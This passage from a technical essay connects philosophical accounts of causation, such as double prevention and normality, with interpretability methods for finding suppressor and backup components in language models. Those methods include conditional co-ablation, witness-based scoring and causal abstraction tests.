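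To support this, Skow tries to build such a failure. Billy runs to save a bottle from a falling branch and kicks a basketball on the way. He catches the branch for a moment, but the ball bounces back and hits him, and he drops the branch on the bottle. Skow says that Billy's running is a cause of the breakage, so transitivity holds. This example is less convincing than his others, since without Billy the branch would have broken the bottle a moment earlier.

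James Woodward gives a different explanation of why the pilot and the gun seem unlike each other. On Skow's summary, Woodward thinks we call double prevention causation when the dependence is *stable*, meaning it would survive many changes in the circumstances. Pulling the trigger of a loaded, cocked gun nearly always makes a difference to whether it fires, whereas Billy's shot makes a difference only if the enemy would have received orders to attack, found Suzy and hit her. In one of Woodward's examples, lactose disables a protein in the bacterium *E. coli* that would otherwise switch off the genes for digesting lactose. He notes that genetics textbooks treat this as causation.

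In Skow's counterexample, two pillars lean against each other. Suzy pushes one away and the other falls. If Suzy hadn't pushed the first pillar and the room had been very slightly warmer or cooler, a second person would have pushed it instead. The fall therefore depends on Suzy's push only at the room's actual temperature. This dependence is unstable, but we still say that her push caused the fall, which counts against a simple version of the stability test. However, the instability comes entirely from a backup, and backups hide the effects of ordinary promoters in the same way. If we held the second person's behaviour fixed, the dependence would be stable again.

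Stability also comes in degrees and applies to both blocking and interrupting, so it is easier to use on a network than Skow's distinction. We could measure it by ablating D on many prompts and counting how often T falls. But Woodward's claim is about when people judge something to be a cause, while Skow's is about when something is a cause.

### The same equations can call for different verdicts

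Hall also considers a case in which a second escort would have shot the enemy down if Billy hadn't. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, but we may still want to give him some credit. If Suzy's plane instead had an invulnerable shield around it, Billy's shot would seem to deserve almost no credit, because nothing the enemy did could have hurt her.

Both versions have the same equations as the backup circuit, with Billy's shot as the primary and the escort or the shield as the backup. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold the backup inactive, which makes the shot a cause in both. Hall suggests that we accept this for the escort because we can easily imagine the escort not firing, while it is much harder to imagine the enemy hitting an invulnerable shield that then fails to protect the plane. Hall isn't confident that this explains why we judge the two versions differently,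 but the equations can't explain it because they are the same in both.

In 2007 Hall turned this kind of comparison into a general objection to theories that rely on structural equations alone. He argued that two cases can have equations of the same form and the same actual values but call for different verdicts. The antidote that provoked a poisoning was one example. Another is an antidote in coffee that nobody poisons, compared with a forest fire started by lightning and a lit match, either of which would have been enough.

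| | Forest fire | Needless antidote |
|---|---|---|
| **Equation** | Fire = lightning or match | Survival = antidote or no poison |
| **What happened** | Lightning and a match | An antidote and no poison |
| **Change that reverses the outcome** | No lightning and no match | No antidote, and poison |
| **Natural verdict** | The match is part of a cause | The antidote did nothing |

The needless antidote is a double preventer with no threat to stop. Under the modified definition, the antidote is part of a cause, as the match is.

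Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and preemption with a strategy that is bound to fail in other cases. It gives the wrong result for one scenario of double prevention and for *switches*, such as a lever that sends a train along one of two tracks to the same station. They propose a different kind of analysis instead of adjusting the counterfactual one again.

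### Defaults and normality

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations and add a ranking of states by how normal they are. Changing the suspected cause, possibly while holding other variables fixed, produces an alternative state. That state counts as evidence of causation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

The normality ranking separates the two columns of the table. A forest with no lightning and no match is more normal than one with both, so the match is still credited as a cause. Poisoned coffee is less normal than coffee with a harmless antidote in it, so the antidote is not. The same rule might separate the second escort from the shield, since a pilot can hold his fire more easily than an invulnerable shield can fail.

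Critics usually object that normality depends on who is judging. Halpern and Hitchcock allow it to reflect what usually happens, what people ought to do and how a thing is supposed to function, and these can conflict. Two people could then agree on what would happen under every intervention and still name different causes. Hall argues that we ordinarily say lightning caused a fire and leave out the oxygen because it is unremarkable, even though it was also a cause. A theory built on normality may therefore explain which causes people mention without determining which causes there are.

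Defenders can reply that the equations remain as objective as before, and that the ranking only makes explicit a judgement people already make. Without such a judgement, every absence that makes a difference would count as a cause. For example, a meteorite's failure to hit Hall's house would be a cause of his typing.

Norms don't clearly solve the problem of absences either. In *Absence and Abnormality*, Vaassen (2022) argues that mechanisms that work by double prevention are counterexamples to two influential ways of using norms to decide which absences are causes. In a healthy muscle, for example, we should expect calcium to move tropomyosin out of the way. The absence of this obstacle is therefore hardly abnormal, but the contraction depends on it.

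In a neural network, we could define a state's normality as how often it occurs, which is measurable, but the result would depend on which text we measured. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default when a user asks a question, but presumably inactive on most ordinary text. If we measured only questions, removing the known-answer features would return the model to a common state, so those features would count as a cause of the answer. If we measured all text, that state would be unusual, and the same features might not count as a cause.

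### A component that only silences a suppressor

Suppose D writes nothing towards T, something is driving S, and S would silence T if D didn't silence S. The verdicts below come from applying each definition to D and are not claims its author made about neural networks.

| Position | Verdict on D | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | T depends on D, but D doesn't help to produce T | Describing D, S and T less finely |
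| Schaffer | D is a cause, like the trigger of a gun | Finding that nothing was driving S |
| Dowe | D is a quasi-cause | Finding that D also writes towards T |
| Skow | D blocks S, so it is not a cause | Finding that S was already suppressing T |
| Woodward | People will call D a cause if the dependence is stable | Testing D on more kinds of prompt |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | D is a cause if the state without it is normal enough | Choosing a different standard of normality |

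Skow's verdict follows from the way a transformer computes. Within a single pass, S takes one value at each position, after D has acted. If D keeps S inactive, S was never suppressing T, so D can only have blocked S. This also applies to the known-answer features, even though the "can't answer" features they suppress are active by default. "By default" means that those features would have been active without D, just as the enemy would have attacked without Billy, not that they were active before D acted.

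Interruption becomes possible when a model writes several tokens. S might suppress a topic for three tokens until D becomes active at the fourth and suppresses S, after which the model starts to discuss the topic. Over the whole passage, D is more like the trigger than like Billy. Yet the connections from D to S and from S to T are the same as within a single pass, and ablating D at the fourth token could have the same effect in both cases. A researcher who adopted Skow's view would therefore have to check what S was doing at earlier tokens before deciding whether D was a cause.

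## How can interacting components be found together?

Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 runs of the model on each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. A 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token, the average in Claude 3.5 Haiku, has about 11 million pairs of active features. This count excludes inactive features, so it would miss any suppressor that is inactive on the prompt.

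Testing pairs of components is not enough when three or more interact, and each extra component in a network doubles the number of possible sets. GPT-2 small's heads form about 2 × 10^43 sets. The three name movers and their eight backups are one of about 9 × 10^15 sets of eleven heads, so trying sets at random would almost certainly never find them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that researchers found the backups by using hypotheses about what the heads do to guide their search, and that such searches don't scale.

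Any practical method can test only a small fraction of the possible sets of components. How it chooses which sets to test determines whether it can find silent suppressors or only hidden backups.

### Removing a known primary first

*Conditional co-ablation*, which Gong and colleagues introduced, requires the researcher to know one or more primary components already. It then looks for components that become more important once the primaries are gone:

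1. Ablate each candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate all the primaries together and leave them ablated.
3. Ablate each candidate again and measure how much the output changes from its value in step 2.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

Each measurement covers the whole vocabulary. If ablating a candidate changes the logit of token i by v_i, and the intact model gives that token probability p_i, the size of the effect is

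Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts, where v̄ is the mean change weighted by the same probabilities. Raising every logit equally leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and by this formula its effect is zero.

With the three name movers as primaries, there are 141 candidates, and the method takes 283 runs per prompt. Testing each candidate with each primary separately would take 567 runs. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of its interactions with every combination of primaries. Three primaries give seven such interactions, and separate testing measures only the three that involve a single primary.

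The next table shows how much the logit difference fell when the researchers zero-ablated these heads. It averaged 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the heads' separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone worsens performance by about 0.3, but removing both worsens it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven separate effects. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

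Conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 76% for a ranking based on step 3 alone and 67% for the best standard attribution score computed from the intact model. Another ranking from the intact model, based on how closely the size of each head's output varies with that of the name movers, reached 93%. Like conditional co-ablation, it requires knowing the primaries. The top of conditional co-ablation's ranking is less reliable, since only four of the first eight heads were documented backups. Gradient estimates did nearly as well as ablation (91% and 94% for two versions) when the researchers took the difference between their values before and after removing the primaries. This could make the approach practical when there are too many components to ablate individually.

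The results depend on removing the right primaries. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets were used as the primaries, backups outranked other heads only about 40% of the time, worse than chance. Using a single name mover gave 94%, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set of name movers lowered the figure to 74%. Rescaling by the final normalisation doesn't explain the result, because freezing the divisors throughout the model raised the figure to 98%.

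Gong and colleagues designed the method to find backups, but it can also find a silent suppressor. In the toy double-prevention circuit, ablating S has no effect at first. After we remove D, S is active and ablating it changes the output by 1, so S scores +1. B gets the same score in the backup circuit after we remove P. Ablating S raises the output and ablating B lowers it, but the score doesn't distinguish the two because the formula squares every change. To tell them apart, we would have to check the sign of each effect in step 3.

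We would also have to think of removing D, which looks like an ordinary promoter. Treating each of the 144 heads as the primary in turn would mean testing every pair. But D has a large effect on its own, unless a second double preventer compensates for it, so we could treat only the heads with the largest separate effects as the primary. For the top ten, this means testing 1,385 pairs.

A suppressor that weakens when its target is removed gets a negative score, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Looking only at the top could therefore miss much of the compensation in name completion. When the researchers removed the name movers, the eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative heads, rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39.

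A high score doesn't show that the primary was suppressing the candidate, because two components that are always active and can each do the task alone would score the same as a primary and its backup. To distinguish these cases, we need to record the candidate's own activity. Removing the name movers made the backups' outputs 15% larger on average, compared with less than 1% for random heads. The backups' direct contribution nearly tripled, so they seem to have mainly changed the content of their outputs rather than gone from inactive to active.

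To test whether this change makes up for the missing name movers, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their original values. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they instead held the outputs of the method's own top eight heads, and by 0.27 with eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. They also measured how much each head compensated for the loss of four kinds of primary, including S-inhibition and induction heads. This measure's rank correlation with the method's score averaged only 0.12, and was 0.20 for the name movers. The score is therefore better for choosing heads to test than for estimating how much they compensate.

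Backups can also mask one another. If a primary has two backups that can each do the whole job, both score zero because neither affects the output by itself. Recording which components become more active after step 2 would help find them, because both would switch on.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid testing large numbers of sets of components. They run an existing circuit-finding method twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and use the two results to infer how a component's inputs combine. They also add an ADDER gate, in which each input makes its own contribution, to the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

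| Gate | Inputs that noising finds | Inputs that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One at most |
| OR | One at most | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

A search can find one input to an OR gate or none, depending on its method. Gradient methods score each input while the others are intact, so noising with gradients finds no inputs. A greedy search permanently removes connections that seem unimportant, and it can remove the first input it tests without any effect. The second input then becomes essential and stays in the circuit, so the search order determines which input is kept.

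Chen and colleagues assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an ADDER gate if both do. Running both searches takes only about twice as much computation as the original search. However, both have to keep about the same number of connections. If one keeps far more, some ADDER connections will appear only in its circuit and be mislabeled.

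The researchers applied this to three search methods on GPT-2 small, using name completion and two other tasks. To check the gate labels, they removed one or two inputs to the same component during name completion. Removing two inputs to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one input to an OR gate did little damage. Removing two inputs to an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one.

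Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising disrupted the tasks more than removing one of the same size found with noising alone, so the combined search had missed less. Its circuits also varied less between runs, as we would expect if the search no longer picked one input to each OR gate arbitrarily. But on average the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mostly theoretical so far.

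The scheme has no gate for negation. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be broken down into their three gates, but AND and OR gates can't make a component less active when one of its inputs becomes more active. An ADDER gate could if one of its terms were negative, but the method measures only the size of the change in the output, so it would give a suppressor and a promoter the same label.

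This can produce misleading labels for double prevention. Suppose S = E AND NOT D, and T = NOT S, where E is active on both inputs and D is active only on the clean one. Noising and denoising each change the output for both connections, D to S and S to T, so both get the ADDER label, as they would in a simple chain of promoters.

Now suppose E and D are both active on the clean input and inactive on the contrast input. S is then inactive on both inputs, and T is active on both.

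| Connection | Noising | Denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to S | S activates and T falls | No effect, because E is silent | AND |
| E to S | No effect, because D still silences S | S activates and T falls | OR |
| S to T | No effect | No effect | None |

E and D feed into the same component, but they seem to belong to different kinds of gate, and the connection through which S suppresses T is missing. The scheme would miss a backup that is inactive on both inputs for the same reason, since swapping its two values changes nothing. It can find redundant components whose activity differs between the inputs.

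The labels can also hide suppression that the method does detect. In the name-completion circuit, Chen and colleagues describe S-inhibition heads as supporting the name movers through AND gates. The name movers do depend on these heads, but the AND label doesn't show that the heads work by reducing attention to the wrong name.

### Scoring sets with witnesses

Another option is to sample sets at random and average the results. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the *witness-integrated set effect* (WISE) for this purpose. Each sample contains a set M of components to patch and a set W of later components to hold at their original values. The components in W are the witnesses, and everything else recomputes normally. With noising, the score of one sample is

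Y(clean) − Y(clean, with M from the contrast input and W held at its clean values),

where Y is the output. WISE is the average score over many samples of M and W. The researchers also define a denoising version, which starts from the contrast input and holds the witnesses at their values there.

In the toy backup circuit, patching P has no effect if B is free to respond. The effect is 1 if B is a witness or is patched along with P. If these three samples are equally likely, the average effect is 2/3, whereas ordinary noising of P gives 0.

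Witnesses make a large difference to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the name movers as one group and the backups as another. Without witnesses, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so the backups looked about five times as important. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which is the order we would expect from their roles. (Gong and colleagues found similar effects for the two groups without witnesses, probably because they set the heads to zero instead of using values from a contrast input.)

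Witnesses have the opposite effect in double prevention, since patching D does nothing while S is held fixed. If S is a witness in half the samples, D gets half the score it would get from ordinary noising. Comparing a component's scores with and without witnesses would therefore be more useful than averaging them. A score that rises when later components are held fixed suggests a primary with a backup, while one that falls suggests a component that works through others, either as a double preventer or as a link in a chain.

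### Learning which sets to test

Estimating WISE for every head takes many samples, which makes it impractical for large models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore developed *JuntaLearner*, which learns during training which sets have large effects. Each head has an adjustable number that controls how often it is drawn. Training repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to every head's number and select the k heads with the highest totals. Do this several times to get several sets.
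2. For each set, choose a fixed share of the later heads as witnesses. This share can be zero.
3. Patch each set on the same batch of prompts and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that seem to make the fall larger and lower those of heads that make it smaller.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 heads to 1 on GPT-2 small and from 142 to 7 on Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are patched together, and smaller sets help separate the heads responsible from those that happened to be sampled with them. The final ranking uses the sum of each head's gradients over all of training, after limiting the influence of any single step.

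This design can find a hidden backup. In the toy backup circuit, patching P and B together lowers the output by 1, but patching either alone has no effect. Both components therefore get credit from sets of two but none from single-component sets, so it matters that the ranking includes the earlier steps.

JuntaLearner is much less suited to finding a silent suppressor, because it favours sets that lower the logit difference as much as possible. Suppose S is silent on both inputs, but only because D suppresses it on the clean one. Patching D alone activates S and lowers the output. Patching both keeps S silent, so the output doesn't fall. Including S makes the set's effect smaller, so training would push S down the ranking. Training would also push down a negative head that suppresses the right answer, because patching that head raises the logit difference. The ranking also doesn't show which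 heads interact or which one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured *kill*, which compares the damage from patching the circuit with the damage from patching every head. A third measure, *net*, subtracts the average damage that patching the circuit does to the model's other tasks. The table shows average circuit recognition scores, which give more weight to small circuits.

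| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time, signed ranking | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient approximation, signed ranking | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner practically tied with noising heads one at a time. The tuned version did better, but it had an advantage because the researchers chose its settings using the same scores on which it was compared. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner was faster, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes for noising every head, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower.

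These results give little support for using witnesses in the search. The best single setting for each of the three models uses none. The researchers estimate from their training runs that holding all eligible later heads fixed lowers all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raises the net score but lowers the other two. One possible reason is that the final evaluation holds nothing fixed, so a ranking based on what heads do when their backups can't respond may be a poor guide to what happens when the backups can. Testing heads in groups seems to help, since starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single heads throughout.

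### An order of tests for a suspected pair

These methods can suggest which components to investigate, but establishing that one particular component suppresses another requires testing the pair directly. We call the earlier component X and the later one Y.

Start with prompts that played no part in finding the pair. On each one, run the model intact, with X removed, with Y removed and with both removed. Record Y's activity and the logits of the right and wrong answers every time. Then remove X once more while holding Y at its original value. These five runs distinguish the main possibilities:

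| Arrangement | Y when X is removed | Output when X is removed | Output when X is removed and Y is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| X suppresses Y, which promotes the output | Rises | Rises | No change |
| X suppresses Y, which suppresses the output | Rises | Falls | No change |
| X suppresses Y, its backup | Rises | Little change | Falls |
| Y cancels part of what X writes | Weakens | Falls a little | Falls much more |
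| X activates Y, which promotes the output | Falls | Falls | No change |
| X and Y can each do the whole job | No change | Little change | Little change |

If removing X makes Y more active, the suppression must run from X to Y, because a later component can't affect an earlier one within a single pass. In the last row, X and Y could be either redundant or irrelevant. Removing both distinguishes these cases, since the output falls if they are redundant. Real components often fit more than one row, so reporting the measured values along with the label is useful.

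If Y responds to X, path patching can show whether the effect is direct. If Y does not respond when only the direct path is patched, X acts through another component, which may be the real suppressor.

The next step is to repeat the measurements on random control pairs. Strong or late components may interact with many others, so the control pairs should come from similar layers and have members with similar separate effects. With 199 control pairs, a suspected pair that is no different from them has a 1 in 200 chance of showing the largest interaction. But if the suspected pair came from a scan of all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small, about 50 pairs could pass this test by chance, so the pair should be compared with many more controls.

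It also helps to change one member of the pair at a time, as Gong and colleagues did with their matched sets of primaries. If we keep Y but replace X with similar components, and Y becomes more active whichever one we remove, Y is probably responding to general damage. If we keep X but replace Y, and many components respond to the loss of X in the same way, Y has no special role as X's target.

After that, check that the result survives a different replacement value and frozen normalisation.

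The last step is to look for a third component if the pair doesn't explain the behaviour. For example, Y may become active when X is removed, but the output may stay the same when both are removed, in which case another backup could be producing it. Conditional co-ablation can then be used to search for that backup, with X and Y as the known primaries.

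## How does causal abstraction test a suppression hypothesis?

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole hypothesis about how a network works, whereas the tests for a suspected pair examine two components at a time. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether the same interventions have matching results in both. Double prevention is easy to write as a causal model, so we can work out which interventions would test it and which questions a perfect result would leave unanswered.

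### Matching a network to a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a small network that compares shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The causal model has a variable for whether each pair matches and an output that compares the two variables. The researchers built the network by hand so that each pair's variable corresponds to four neurons.

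An *interchange intervention* uses activation patching to test such a correspondence. Suppose the clean input is a pair of triangles, followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". In the contrast input, the first pair doesn't match. If we give the first variable its value from the contrast input, neither pair counts as matching, and the causal model predicts "true". If the correspondence holds, copying the activations of the four corresponding neurons from the contrast input should also change the network's output to "true".

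To decide which activations mean "the first pair matches", researchers run each input through both the network and the causal model. They then assign the variable's value on that input to the four neurons' activations on it. Activations that no input produces get no value. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, the hypothesis fails immediately.

The causal model is an abstraction of the network if every such intervention has matching results. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both. But the score compares only outputs, while the full definition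 also covers intermediate variables. To test whether D silences S, it therefore helps to record S's activity after patching D.

Ablation also fits this framework, but with a much simpler causal model, whose only intermediate variable is whether the component is ablated. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

### A test of double prevention

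Let E and C be two properties of the input. E drives the suppressor, and C activates the double preventer:

D = C

S = E and not D

T = not S.

There are four kinds of input.

| Input | D | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any of the four inputs can be the clean input and any can be the contrast input, which gives 16 pairs. For each pair, we can patch S or D. The next table shows which patches change S.

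| Clean input | Contrast: E and C | Contrast: E only | Contrast: C only | Contrast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E and C** | None | S or D | None | D |
| **E only** | S or D | None | S or D | S |
| **C only** | None | S | None | None |
| **Neither** | None | S | None | None |

Patching S changes its value in only six pairs, those in which exactly one input is "E only". In nine of the other ten, S is inactive on both inputs, and in the tenth it is active on both. The causal model predicts no change in these ten pairs, so a component that does nothing would pass all ten. These pairs can show that a component was badly chosen if patching it changes T for some other reason, but they give no evidence that S suppresses T.

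These pairs also inflate the accuracy score. If all 16 are equally common, a component that does nothing scores 10/16, or 62.5%. If "E only" makes up a share p of the inputs and we pair inputs at random, the score is

1 − 2p(1 − p),

which is 82% when p is 10% and 98% when p is 1%. It is therefore important to report accuracy separately for the pairs in which S changes. On those pairs, a component that does nothing scores zero.

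Patching D changes S in four pairs. In four others, patching changes D, but the clean input lacks E, so S should stay inactive and T should stay active. If T's activation drops anyway, D does something besides suppressing S. Patching D can also activate S in pairs where patching S has no effect, for example when the clean input has both E and C and the contrast input has neither.

When patching D makes T fall, S may be responsible, or D may also affect T in another way. To find out, we can patch D and S together, using a different contrast input for each. Starting from "E and C", we take D's activation from "E only", which deactivates D, and S's activation from "neither", which keeps S silent. Under the causal model, T should stay active. If T falls, D has another route to T.

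This joint test can reveal a problem even when the network passes every test of D and S alone. Suppose there is a second suppressor, U:

U = E and C and not D

T = not S and not U.

U is silent on ordinary inputs because C activates D, and patching S doesn't change that. Patching D can activate U, but only when it also activates S, which silences T anyway. The results of patching either one alone therefore match the causal model, even though the model omits U. In the joint test, U becomes active while S is held silent, so T falls, contrary to the model's prediction.

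With one clean input and two contrast inputs, there are 64 joint interventions, and this network matches the causal model on 58 of them (91%). The six failures are systematic, because the suppressor that the hypothesis leaves out causes all of them.

### Renaming the suppressor

Even a perfect score on every test can't establish that S is a suppressor. To see why, define a new variable R that is active when S is silent:

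R = not S.

Substituting R into the equations gives

R = D or not E

T = R.

Now D promotes R, and R promotes T. The only negation left is in the connection from E to R. The next table compares the two causal models' predictions for T.

| What we patch | Prediction using S | Prediction using R |
|---|---|---|
| The part matched to S or R | not S, with S from the contrast input | R, with R from the contrast input |
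| D | not (E and not D), with D from the contrast input | D or not E, with D from the contrast input |
| Both | not S, with S from its contrast input | R, with R from its contrast input |

The predictions in each row are logically the same. The network's behaviour is the same too, because an interchange intervention only copies activations from one run to another, whatever we call them. The two causal models must therefore get the same accuracy on any network and any set of inputs, whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

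Matching activations to values doesn't help either, because the values come from the causal model, so activations that counted as S = 0 now count as R = 1. Geiger and colleagues call a change of variables that loses no information a *bijective translation*, and regard the two versions as equivalent descriptions of the same causal system.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By that standard, "S suppresses T" and "R promotes T" are the same interpretation, so we need evidence about how the network implements it to call the component a suppressor. As an example, we use two networks, each with a neuron h that we match to S or R, and count any positive value of T as active.

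| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **h** | max(0, E − D) | max(0, 1 − E + D) |
| **T** | max(0, 1 − h) | h |
| **h on "E only"** | 1 | 0 |
| **h on the other inputs** | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| **Weight from h to T** | −1 | +1 |
| **Accuracy of either causal model** | 100% | 100% |
| **Zero-ablating h on "E and C"** | T stays at 1 | T falls to 0 |
| **Zero-ablating h on "E only"** | T rises to 1 | T stays at 0 |

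In network 1, h is usually inactive and lowers T when it fires, so it is a suppressor. In network 2, h is usually active and T falls when h becomes inactive, so it is a promoter. The neuron's resting activity and the signs of the weights distinguish the two networks. Zero ablation does too, though zero is a less natural default for an attention head or a direction in the residual stream.

An abstraction can also hide suppression that is visible in the weights. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. The first number excites one neuron and the second inhibits it, and the roles are reversed for another neuron. In the simplified causal model, a single variable represents which number is larger, and the output copies that number. We could say that this variable suppresses the smaller number or that it selects the larger one. Their two extended examples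 are about comparing shapes and sorting lists, so they don't show how well the method works on a hypothesis about suppression.

### Searching for a variable spread across neurons

A suppressor may not have its own neurons. It may instead correspond to a direction in the model's activations that involves many neurons at once. *Distributed alignment search*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for such directions:

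1. Take the activation vector h at one layer and rotate it into new coordinates, z = Qh. The rotation Q loses no information.
2. Choose k of the new coordinates to represent S.
3. Run the network on a clean and a contrast input. Copy those k coordinates from the contrast run into the clean run, rotate back and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, and use gradients to improve Q. The network's own weights stay fixed.

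*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures accuracy on interventions that weren't used to train the rotation. It trains separate rotations for different values of k and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids this manual search by learning how many coordinates to use. Coordinates that don't represent any variable can hold activity irrelevant to the behaviour, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.

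The search makes the renaming problem worse because reversing one of the new axes gives an equally good alignment. A positive value along that axis therefore doesn't mean that the suppressor is active.

A perfect alignment can also be misleading about what the coordinates represent. The original study found perfect alignments for whether two things are equal and for whether one word entails another. But the representation of entailment, unlike the representation of equality, could be split into representations of the individual words.

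Similarly, the k coordinates for S could hold E and D separately, with a later layer computing T = D or not E. Patching all k coordinates would then have exactly the effect the causal model predicts for S, even in the joint test, although the network has no separate suppressor. To check for this, we would look for smaller sets of coordinates that carry only E or only D.

Patching a direction can activate a suppressor that the network doesn't normally use. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes experiments in which Makelov and colleagues patched what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace had the same effect, so the result didn't show that the behaviour depended on the first direction. The paper lists several assumptions behind activation patching, including that it doesn't activate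 dormant parallel circuits.

A toy example shows how a silent suppressor could violate this assumption. Suppose the real suppressor, G, is 1 on "E only" and 0 otherwise. At the layer we are searching, there are two other coordinates:

- h₁ has the same values as G, but nothing reads it.
- h₂ is 0 on every input, but would suppress T if it were active.

The target is

T = max(0, 1 − G − 2h₂).

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. But if the search chooses the diagonal direction between them, patching along it changes each coordinate by 1/2 whenever h₁ differs by 1 between the two inputs.

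| Clean input | Contrast input | G | h₂ after patching | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and C | E only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E only | E and C | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Both results match the predictions for S, as do the results for all the other pairs. The diagonal direction therefore scores 100%, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the suppression on ordinary inputs.

Requiring the patched value to be normal doesn't prevent this, because the value copied along the diagonal occurs on an ordinary input but never in combination with the clean values of the other coordinates. Comparing the whole patched vector with ordinary activations would reveal the problem, since h₂ is never 0.5 or −0.5 without an intervention.

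### How flexible can the map be?

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that arbitrarily flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then perform the computation we wanted to attribute to the network, because it can identify the input from the activations, compute the variable's value itself, and select activations that lead to the predicted output.

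Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. With flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on name completion in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. On the shape-comparison task, their accuracy was over 80% in randomly initialised networks. A perfect score from such a map would therefore not show that a network had learned to suppress anything.

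Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but it could miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues don't want the theory to assume linearity. They consider it an empirical question whether a particular way of dividing up a network is useful. That is reasonable, but the results with random weights show that accuracy alone can't establish whether a division is useful.

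A useful control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network with the same kind of map. If the score is just as high, the alignment is little evidence of what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score on name completion becomes simpler as training continues. Reporting the simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than reporting only the best score.

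### Which explanation does the evidence identify?

Restricting the map still doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that several circuits, interpretations and alignments met the usual criteria. Sun and Toneva likewise regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements an algorithm.

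*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran an automated search three times for each of five sets of tokens in each model, producing 75 circuits.

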